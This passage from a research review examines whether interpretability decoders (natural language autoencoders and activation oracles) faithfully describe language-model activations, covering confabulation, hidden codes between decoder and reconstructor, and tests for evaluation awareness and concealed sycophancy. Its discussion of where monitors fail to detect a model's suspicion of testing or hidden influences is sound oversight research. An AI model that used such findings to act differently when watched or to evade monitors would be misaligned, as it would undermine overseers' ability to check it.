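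AVPO makes it easier to identify when the answering model supplied part of a correct answer. If the reconstruction mentions only Dallas and the final answer is "Texas", the answering model supplied the state. But the inverter is also a language model, and it can add things from its knowledge or training before the answering model receives the text. One source sentence described a patient named Mrs Wicks. AVPO reconstructed her name as "GD", and three question-trained decoders gave it as "Mrs. G" or "Mrs. GD". Zhao and colleagues suggest that the activation contained something that decodes to this name. The methods also shared training texts, so they may have learned the same wrong guess.

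On 250 such clinical summaries, AVPO invented a name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the question-trained decoders. The two-stage design seems to explain the difference, since AVPO's rate was already 6% before preference training. When the reconstruction contains no name, the answering model can answer that there is none, whereas the other decoders were trained on questions that always had an answer. AVPO recovered the right name in only 3% of cases, compared with at most 9% for the others.

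Preference training also made the reconstructions longer and more repetitive. With Mistral as both target model and inverter, more than half of them consisted largely of repeated phrases after four rounds. Some information disappeared too. On the clinical summaries, with Llama as both target and inverter, AVPO gave the patient's sex correctly 96% of the time before preference training and 70% after, the same as the score with no text at all. A question-trained decoder reading the same layer was right every time. The activation clearly contained the patient's sex, so when a decoder reports it and a reconstruction omits it, the difference isn't evidence that the decoder has read anything beyond the input.

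## What a good reconstruction score shows about an explanation

AVPO is trained on questions about the source text, so its designers had to choose them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions, because its training rewards only how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the decoder's description. A close match shows that the description distinguishes this activation from most others. But the description can still contain false claims and omit everything the target model inferred from the text.

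### The loss and the variance explained

Let h be an activation scaled to length one, z the decoder's description of it, and ĥ(z) the vector that the reconstructor produces from z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both models to reduce

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where the average covers activations from a large collection of texts and the descriptions the decoder writes for them. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

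FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. NLAs typically start reinforcement learning at 0.3 to 0.4, so descriptions that only imitate Claude's summaries of the text already get about half of the final score.

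### Why a description of the input scores well

In a fixed target model, the input text determines the activation. An ideal reconstructor would base its guess on the average of all the activations that could have led the decoder to write the description, so its error would depend on how much those activations vary. A description therefore scores well if it greatly narrows the possible activations. "A formal history of Korea that breaks off in the name of a chronicle" does this because it fits very few texts, though it mentions nothing the target model computed. "The model has retrieved Texas" would also narrow the activations, to those produced by texts that bring Texas to mind. Both kinds of statement can raise the score, so we can't tell from the score which kind a description relies on.

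Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, checked whether the input text itself would score well. The experiment used a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and a score based on the cosine between the rebuilt and original activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

r̃ = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and unrelated ones, so r̃ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The NLA's descriptions scored 0.84, which corresponds very roughly to an FVE of 0.7. When the reconstructor received the input text instead of a description, the score was 0.27.

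Dingeto concludes that the descriptions carry much more than a restatement of the input, and attributes only part of the gap to the reconstructor's familiarity with their style. But since the input determines the activation, no description can contain information about the activation that the input lacks. The reconstructor had trained only on descriptions, so its score of 0.27 may mostly reflect an unfamiliar format. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor, which trained on raw text, did much better with only the last 12 tokens, though for a different Qwen model. The low score suggests that this NLA isn't succeeding by copying its input word for word, since its reconstructor reconstructs poorly from a copy, but it could still be succeeding by summarizing the input.

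### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the input text. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

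They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Recurrence is therefore a useful guide for readers, but we should expect the same pattern from text inversion, because attention carries the same earlier text to neighbouring positions. A wrong guess can also recur if the decoder recovers the same gist each time and fills in the details the same way.

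*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four public NLAs from Anthropic. A judge model split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. It found that the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Yet the descriptions were informative enough that a judge that saw only a description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

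Lek and colleagues then trained three NLAs by the same method and measured confabulation with an index that combines the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects. The index rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). The share of unsupported claims alone also rose, by up to 11 points. These results differ from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' partly because the index includes writing quality, which also declined in the Claude NLAs. Since both FVE and the index change during training, the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

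A claim that is false about the text may still be true about the activation. The description discussed earlier named a real Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. The decoder may have supplied the name from its own training, or the target model may have retrieved it while processing the text. In the second case, the description reported content the target model had computed but wrongly presented it as part of the text. Checking claims against the input would count both cases as confabulation.

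Checking the descriptions against the activation itself gave more favourable results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with the output of sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of learned features, and generally found strong agreement. They caution that the agreement is hard to measure precisely because the descriptions are often more specific than the features.

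### Which claims the score depends on

If the reconstructor uses a claim, removing it should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text's subject also raised the error more than deleting unrelated false ones. These trends hold on average but are noisy in individual texts, so the error is only a weak test of any particular claim.

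Dingeto instead changed each claim to a false alternative and left the rest of the description alone. If z is the original description and z¬c is the version with claim c changed, the drop in score is

Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z¬c)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold τ. This test works only if the edits are small. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor made invalid edits about a third of the time, mostly because it also rewrote nearby material, and this inflated the number of grounded claims about sevenfold. The model used for the reported results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

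The descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 32 of 1,517 specific claims (2.1%) were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Dingeto treats these figures as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related control, where the activation was known to encode a topic, the score recovered that topic only 28% of the time. If the claim-flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, but the two tests differ so much that this is only a rough guide. The claim-flip test could also miss a grounded claim because a description may repeat a fact, so that changing one mention leaves another intact. It could also miss claims that each contribute little to the score. If a score of 0.84 came equally from twenty claims, each would contribute about 0.04, which is below the 0.05 threshold.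 The lower threshold of 0.02 would catch those claims, but only 4.2% of claims pass it.

Part of the reason seems to be that specific facts are hard to read from a single activation. After correction for chance, Dingeto's linear probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time. Averaging activations over many positions raised the figure for gist to about 50%. The probes show only that the missing facts are hard to read linearly, though Dingeto describes them as largely absent from the activation. But Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that a last-token activation almost always identifies the whole text.

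The score still depends heavily on the content words as a group. Replacing all of them with filler reduced it from 0.84 to 0.04, while replacing the function words, such as "the" and "of", reduced it only to 0.72. Changing one claim has little effect because the new claim usually stays on the same subject. Dingeto also tried two methods of training the decoder to make more grounded claims. Each method raised the quantity it rewarded, but neither improved the results of the claim-flip test.

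### False claims that carry information

A decoder and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced FVE much, and the reductions did not grow during training. In Dingeto's experiment, paraphrasing lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75.

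These results make it unlikely that the NLAs rely on a code in the exact wording, but they don't rule out a code in the claims themselves. For example, if "market" stood for "forest", a careful paraphrase or translation would keep the false claim that the scene is a market, and the reconstructor could still decode it.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on stories built from a template. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description said she was at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The description also predicted, wrongly, that Mia would paint. The activation came before her next activity in the story, so it could not contain that activity. Changing "paint" still lowered the score by 0.14, so the word must have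 conveyed something else.

Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with the decoder, the proportion of grounded claims in the affected categories fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Claims that were true and grounded still affected the score. The stories use tiny vocabularies, which probably make codes easier to develop. Dingeto does not report finding codes in the public NLA.

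A different start to training can produce a similar gap between score and truth in a full-sized language model. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) first taught an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to make implausible statements, then trained it on reconstruction as usual. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that this NLA reached a reconstruction score (FVE) of 0.68 with 0.7% of its claims plausible, while an ordinary NLA reached 0.70 with 7.6% plausible. The ordinary NLA had begun at 21%, so reconstruction training made its claims less plausible. A language model judged plausibility, so the absolute percentages depend on how strict it was. The roughly tenfold difference in plausible claims between two NLAs with almost equal scores is more informative.

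### Identifying an activation and choosing the true account

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï) separates two tasks that a description might support. Identification is working out which activation the description belongs to, and discrimination is telling a true account of that activation from a false one. Training rewards only identification, because the loss compares each reconstruction with a single activation and never with a competing account.

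To test both, Denamganaï used a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from real chatbot conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closer to the original activation won. This procedure should favour the NLA, since the reconstructor was trained with the decoder and the comparison uses the activation, which a human reader never sees.

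The identification test compared each correct description with descriptions of activations from other conversations. The correct description won all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. The discrimination test compared the original description with a version in which another model had changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

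How far each change moved the reconstruction from the target helps explain the difference. Changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and actual activations by 0.06 degrees on average, compared with 1.78 degrees for a light paraphrase that kept every claim and 23.86 degrees for another conversation's description. Rewording the account therefore worsened the reconstruction more than making it false in nearly the same words. There was still a weak signal of truth, because swapping single words without deliberately falsifying a claim gave results between 48% and 51%.

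The 60.2% figure may understate how well the NLA discriminates. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but Lek and colleagues found no support in the source text for most claims from what appears to be the same public NLA. If the original claim is false, the test compares two false accounts, and neither should score higher. Changing only claims that the conversation confirms would remove this problem.

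These experiments test only claims about the transcript, such as whether a user asked about trademarks or copyright, which an auditor can check by reading the conversation. Denamganaï did not compare against a monitor that reads the transcript, but such a monitor should do very well. The experiments give no direct evidence about claims such as "the model plans to refuse". The NLA might discriminate better on such claims if plans are more prominent in the activation than details of the input, or it might do worse.

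Perfect identification doesn't show that an NLA reads computed content either, since a summary of a conversation is enough to tell it apart from 39 others. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's conclusion that public NLAs largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could still use another model's descriptions, although the switch lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

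### Does identifying a state explain it?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the test itself, so a better score would not solve it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A description of an internal state is faithful if the role it gives the state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction test checks only whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.
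3. To rebuild the activation, a description has to identify the state, but it does not have to describe the state's role.
4. A statement about the role affects the score only by moving the rebuilt vector. A false statement that moves the vector to the same place scores just as well.

A high score therefore doesn't show that a description is right about the state's role. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which an NLA describes as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the state, and if they are enough for the reconstructor, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score.

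A true statement about the role can raise the score by helping to identify the state. If the decoder wrote "softening bad news" only when the target model was doing so, the phrase would narrow down the possible activations. But the score would rise because the decoder used the phrase consistently, and the codes in Dingeto's stories show that false words can raise it as much if the decoder uses them consistently enough.

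Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' claim-deletion test can't settle this, because they deleted only claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld also read its results as evidence that the score measures closeness to the text. They argue that a score measuring truth would penalise false claims equally, whether or not they were related to the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not treat the score as proof, and their causal checks are the best reply. Using the same steering method as for the rabbit and the mouse, they edited a description so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often. They argue that the description captured the model's belief about the reward, because the edit changed only the word for the reward and not the answer.

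Šekrst and Geld accept the result but reply that the intervention verified the description, because a false description could have scored just as high. They also question whether the state was a belief. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty.

The causal check is still much better evidence than the score. If "reward" had been an arbitrary code for something unrelated, replacing it with "penalty" would probably not have changed the model's choices in the expected direction. But the check supports only the claims it tests, and most claims in a description are never tested this way. Šekrst and Geld propose making the check routine by editing the statement about the state's role and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they would mark the statement as unverified.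 If it does, they would use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and test the statement against the model's behaviour.

### A reward that depends on more than the average

Lek and colleagues identify another weakness in the usual loss and propose a different one. Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations compatible with a description z. When both the activation and the reconstruction have length one, the lowest possible expected loss is

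2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

so the loss depends on the description only through that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best possible loss is 2 with or without the description. The decoder gets no reward for information that could be useful to a reader.

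Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy activation and the description. The reconstructor has to work out what noise was added. In the example, a noisy activation might lie between right and up. The word "horizontal" then helps, because it rules out up. If ε is the noise and ε̂ the reconstructor's estimate of it, the decoder's reward is

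R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

where λ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, and the integral runs from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation. With an ideal reconstructor, "horizontal" earns about one bit more than an uninformative description, as it should for halving the possibilities.

In the results below, "standard" means an NLA that Lek and colleagues trained with the usual loss. "Classification" is a judge's accuracy on questions about the source text when the judge sees only the description. "Behaviour" is the judge's score, out of 100, for predicting whether the target model answers, refuses or asks for clarification.

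| Target model | Version | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Classification | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Public | 92.6% | 2.45 | 79.4% | 82.7 |
| | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 74.9 |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Public | 83.1% | 1.78 | 84.7% | 83.4 |
| | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 82.4 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 84.8 |
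| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 73.6 |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims than the standard version for every model, by 8.5 to 17 points, but even in its best result about three in five claims were unsupported. Classification accuracy changed little. The score for predicting behaviour, which is closer to what an auditor needs than classifying the text, improved for Gemma but fell by 2 points for Qwen and 4 for Apertus.

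The improvement is also in accuracy about the source text. The judge did not assess claims about hidden computation, so a decoder that got better at summarising its input would show the same improvement. Lek and colleagues rely on automated judges and warn that they cannot attribute the gains to the new reward alone, because of differences in how they ran the models. That reward still depends only on how well a description predicts the activation, so a false claim can increase the reward if the reconstructor has learned to use that claim.

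## Held-out prompts and identical text with different internal states

Researchers usually test decoders on new prompts, because a decoder that has only memorised its training answers will fail on them. But text inversion also works on new prompts. A decoder that can recover "Dallas" from one activation can recover "Denver" from another, even if the prompt containing "Denver" was not in its training data.

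### What new prompts and new tasks rule out

A stricter test holds out whole types of task. Karvonen and colleagues evaluate their oracles on tasks far from the training distribution, which also rules out the possibility that the oracles succeed by using learned answer formats. For example, an oracle might learn that the answer to a certain kind of question is usually "yes", but this would stop helping when the format changed.

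The ability to recover text also carries over to new tasks. Li and colleagues' inverters worked on a dataset they had not trained on, and the oracles could recover tokens from a reasoning model's chain of thought after training on web pages and chat logs. In one unfamiliar task, the decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained longest on preceding tokens wrote out text instead of answering, so text inversion generalised to that task but question answering did not.

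Some of Karvonen and colleagues' new tasks, such as reporting facts that fine-tuning put into the target model's weights, do resist text inversion because the prompt doesn't contain the facts. A familiar task whose prompt also left out the answer would be just as good a control.

New prompts can also share a shortcut with the old ones. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its response whenever it recognises an evaluation. They tested whether oracles and other tools could predict the sign from earlier activations. In BBH, a set of reasoning problems, every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, where 0.5 is chance. An oracle reading an activation from the start of the prompt separated the two groups almost perfectly.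 Holding out half of these prompts would not expose the shortcut, because the held-out prompts also begin with "Answer" or "Make".

### The same tokens after different text

A stronger design gives the decoder activations from identical tokens in two runs of the target model, where something earlier has put the model in a different state in each run. A decoder that only restates those tokens should give the same answer both times.

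Jakkli and colleagues describe two tests of this kind in a forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. For the first, they made 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was complete and the other lacked a key fact. In one pair, for example, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gives only its floor area. They selected 54 segments of the target model's reasoning that don't reveal whether the problem is complete, such as "That means we only need to". They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

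| Problem | Tokens under the oracle | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem's reasoning | 57% |

When the tokens were identical, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, whether or not the problem was complete. Its rate rose to 78% only when the model wrote its own words about the incomplete problem, so those words may have influenced the oracle more than the model's state did. The oracle never identified what was missing, although the post's summary reports one success. It also hallucinated gaps in complete problems.

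The result counts against the oracle only if the activations contained a readable sign of the gap. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that activations after different prompts almost certainly differ, but the difference could be very hard to extract from the activations of a few words. A probe that separated the complete problems from the incomplete ones on the same tokens would settle this, but Jakkli and colleagues report none for this task. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their own benchmark, warn that it may be impossible for oracles. The segments are also much shorter than the 20 tokens they recommend. Comparing classifications can also miss a change in the oracle's probabilities too small to flip its answer.

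The second test started with cases where the oracle had correctly explained why Qwen3-32B was about to backtrack. Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason, without changing the tokens whose activations the oracle read. Many edits stopped the model from backtracking or made it backtrack for an unrelated reason. In the 15 cases they report, the oracle gave the new reason in eight, kept its old answer in five, and gave a wrong new answer in two.

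In one case, Qwen had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity. The oracle, reading activations only from the tokens ". Wait,", answered that the assistant was exploring algebraic identities. After the researchers replaced the identity with a check of the last digit, the oracle answered that the model was uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". The new answer is correct, but the edited text mentions the units digit just before ". Wait,". In all eight cases where the oracle's answer updated correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens the oracle read.

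These eight answers show that the oracle used more than the tokens whose activations it was given, since those tokens had not changed. It probably used information about the preceding words, which attention had carried forward. A test with identical tokens can therefore show that a decoder does more than restate those tokens, but it can't rule out text inversion. A nearby keyword may also be the right answer, because models often backtrack on what they have just written. A more informative edit would change the model's reason for backtracking without stating that reason in the text.

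Bauer and colleagues include a similar test, called "Not Just Reading Tokens", in AObench. It takes activations on the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. They consider it a relatively clean test of whether an oracle uses information specific to the activations. Their changes to training improved the score significantly, but an oracle that became better at recovering earlier text would also score higher.

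### Answers that follow a user's preference

Jakkli and colleagues also studied reasoning that conceals why the model chose its answer. They used Scruples, a dataset of everyday ethical disputes, to gather about 200 prompts where a hint about the user's preference reliably flips Qwen3-32B's answer. The model then justifies its new answer without mentioning what the user wants.

Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" Given the full response, the oracle distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.60, but showed little signal at most other positions. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but they tested the probe on its own training data and warn that this figure is probably too high.

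Both numbers are hard to interpret. The post describes a dataset of 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without. If the 0.60 comes from those 20 prompts alone, its standard error is about 0.13, so it is consistent with both chance and fairly good detection. The probe may also have learned something other than sycophancy. If responses to hinted prompts always argue for B and the others always argue for A, a probe can separate them by detecting which answer they argue for.

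*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* lists this task among three where text inversion cannot help. Inverting the chain of thought would not help, because it never mentions the user's preference. But the hint is in the prompt, and attention can carry it into later activations, so an oracle could have answered correctly by recovering the hint. Because this shortcut was available, the weak result is worse for the oracle than it first appears, and a strong result would not have shown that the oracle had detected the hint's influence on the model.

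Bauer and colleagues reply that the results are near chance largely because the oracles tend to answer "No". In their experience, asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can easily change accuracy by 20 percentage points. Their own sycophancy test also uses Scruples, and on it the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83.

This is a good argument against using accuracy, but Jakkli and colleagues' 0.60 was already an AUC. A bias toward answering "No" could explain that score only if they calculated the AUC from the oracle's final answers instead of its probabilities. The two results may differ for other reasons, such as the target model or the number of activations.

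The AUC of 0.83 shows that the oracle's probabilities contain a strong signal, but the signal may come from the text. Bauer and colleagues report no text-only score for this task. The oracle could have recovered a hint about the user's preference, if the prompts contained one, or detected that the reasoning was one-sided. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* includes sycophancy among five tasks meant to stress-test monitors that read the chain of thought, so the reasoning alone may reveal little. A fair baseline would need the user's message as well as the reasoning, because the oracle's activations reflect that message.

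### Changing the state without changing the text

A fixed model always produces the same internal state from the same text, so changing the state without changing the text requires intervening on the model, for example by adding a vector to its activations or altering its weights.

Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" vector to the target model at strengths from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.15, the model's reply to a question about its day was nearly identical to the one without the vector, and a language model given only the reply detected no change. The oracle's answers included "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". At 0.5 the reply itself began "Ahoy, matey!", and at 1.0 it was a string of 4s.

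If the reply doesn't mention the sea, text inversion can't explain why the oracle did. But the experiment tested only one concept, and the post quotes none of the oracle's answers at strength 0. Those answers would show whether it sometimes produces such descriptions anyway.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a larger experiment on natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They used vectors for 58 concepts and 48 passages of educational web text. At layer 12 of Qwen3-8B they changed the activation h at every token to

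h + αmv

where v is the concept's vector scaled to length one, m is the median length of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength, usually 1. A judge then checked whether the NLA's description noticeably referred to the concept. The model read existing passages instead of writing a response, so the vector could not change the text. Detection continued to improve for most of training. The standard NLA reported concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, the layer it had trained on, which suggests that the intervening layers make an injected concept harder to read.

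Changing the weights gives a similar test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compares copies of four models fine-tuned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". On identical text, the NLA named the word a copy was trained to conceal at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The second figure is a baseline of the kind the pirate experiment lacked, since it measures how often the decoder produces these words when they are not the secret.

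These experiments show that decoders can read content that is absent from the text, but not that they can read a judgement the model formed on its own, which may be much weaker than an added vector. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model for a test may work much like adding a strong vector, which would help explain why oracles do so well on such models.

### Whether a model suspects a test

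Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to look for Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it is being evaluated, a state that nobody planted. They take 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, get a description of the activation at each one, and have a language model grade the descriptions. If any of the 50 descriptions refers to a test, they count the transcript as showing awareness. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but this checks only whether the grader classifies the descriptions correctly, not whether the descriptions are true.

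The researchers then made three changes that should affect the model's suspicion:

| Change | User's prompt | Model's response | Effect on measured awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Different | Different | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% for coding transcripts from real use |
| A vector added towards or away from "being tested" | Same | Sampled again | Rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
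| Prompts rewritten to be more realistic | Different | Different | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, no response mentioned a test, so the measure detects more than explicit statements of suspicion. It could still depend on other features of the text.

The text differs both between evaluations and real use and between original and rewritten prompts, so a decoder that recovered the text and judged for itself whether it looked like a test would produce the same pattern. Some descriptions that counted as awareness suggest this, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a public set of programming tasks. The decoder is a copy of Claude and could recognise a well-known benchmark from recovered text. The 4% of coding transcripts is two out of 50, and both were conversations about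 designing evaluations. The topic of those conversations is a more likely cause of the descriptions than any suspicion by the model that it was being tested.

The steering experiment keeps the prompt fixed, but the NLA reads activations from the model's new response, so the vector can change the text that the NLA might recover. The researchers also add the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may be describing the vector itself, as in the pirate experiment. Running the steered responses through the unsteered model and applying the NLA there would measure the effect of the text alone.

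One result suggests that the NLA is not simply restating nearby text. Some responses in the blackmail test include explicit statements that the scenario may be a test. Yet measured awareness was lower than the rate of such statements, and even the descriptions of tokens next to them did not express awareness. A decoder that mainly repeated the surrounding words should have reflected that suspicion. But the result also shows that the measure can miss suspicion that the model states explicitly.

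Šekrst and Geld raise a different objection. They accept that the three experiments show that some internal state differs between evaluation and deployment, but argue that it might represent a prompt's artificiality or a benchmark's format, which would respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested. The steering vector is some evidence against this, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it by comparing a prompt saying the model is being tested with a matched control. That evidence is weak if the NLA is only reading the vector back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that measured awareness rises and falls with the model's suspicion. They warn against treating the scores as absolute rates of suspicion and recommend using them only to compare evaluations or conditions.

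### "Russian" before any plausible cue

The language-switching case is harder to explain by text inversion. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before the word "vodka" in the prompt. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the decoder could not have inferred "Russian" from "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

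Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out the possibility that the NLA mentions foreign languages indiscriminately and is sometimes right by chance.

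The decoder could still have inferred the language itself. The problem came from faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and the researchers typically fine-tune their NLAs for Claude from early versions of Claude models. If the decoder's starting version had already trained on that data, it might have learned to associate slightly unusual English with a particular language, just as the target model had. It could then recover the English text and infer "Russian" from that text rather than read it from the activation. A decoder built from a model that hadn't trained on the faulty data would test this. Another test would be to run the NLA on similar prompts that the target model answered in English, where mentions of Russian should be less common if the NLA reads the target model's state.

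### Recovered context or a judgement by the model

Let W be the tokens whose activations the decoder reads, and C the text before them. In a fixed model, the activation H depends on both, so H = f(C, W). Keeping W the same removes only what the decoder could learn from W. If the model is confused because C omits a fact, a decoder that recovers C may report confusion based on the omission, even if it can't read the confusion itself.

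A better test needs cases where the context and the model's judgement suggest different answers. Suppose the model receives two incomplete problems and detects the gap in only one. A decoder that recovers the problems and checks them itself may report confusion for both, whereas one that reads the model's judgement should report it only for the problem where the model detected the gap.

Bazzani and Mossing's hint-influence test comes close to this design. Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by a question with the square beside a wrong one. In cases where Qwen gets the last question wrong, the decoder has to tell whether the square caused the error. The researchers check by removing that square. If Qwen then answers correctly, the hint influenced it, and if Qwen gives the same wrong answer, it didn't. Every item contains a misleading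 hint, so a decoder can't succeed just by recovering the hint. The two groups, with 438 items each, are also matched on difficulty, which makes it harder to guess from the question whether Qwen needed a hint to go wrong.

An earlier evaluation by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks similar but tests whether the square marks correct answers, which is a fact about the text. On Bazzani and Mossing's version, the NLAs improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but further training and design changes didn't help. Activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise, which could explain both this plateau and the negative result in *Would this change your answer?*

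Donnelly and colleagues provide a comparable test for evaluation awareness, because the § sign records whether the model recognised an evaluation in a particular response. They measure prediction within each benchmark, so a decoder can't score well just by telling benchmarks from ordinary use. With the best of 18 ways of asking the question and reading the activation, the oracle reached a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks, one of them the flawed BBH. The base model, without the oracle's training, reached 0.580 under the same selection, so the training added little. The best linear probe reached 0.661, and another method, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.717, so the activations probably contained some information that the oracle missed.

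## Facts that exist only in the target model's weights

In tests of evaluation awareness, the prompt contains whatever the target model reacts to, so a decoder may recover that material and react to it the same way. Researchers can prevent this by fine-tuning the target model on facts the decoder has never seen, then prompting it with text that doesn't state them. If the decoder reports one of these facts, it may have guessed, but it can't have recovered the fact from the text or learned it in its own training.

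A decoder's failure to name such a fact is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning stores facts in the weights, but a fact reaches an activation only if the target model retrieves it while processing the prompt. The decoder may have missed the fact, or the activation may not have contained it.

### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a test of this kind, called PersonaQA, around 72 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Two language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on all of these roughly 36,000 texts. They then ran the target model on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and had a decoder complete phrases such as "The favorite food of". They tested two decoders, Patchscopes and one trained by Pan and colleagues' method, neither of which had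 seen the biographies.

PersonaQA has three versions. In the correlated version, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. In the invented version, the people and their world are fantasy, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

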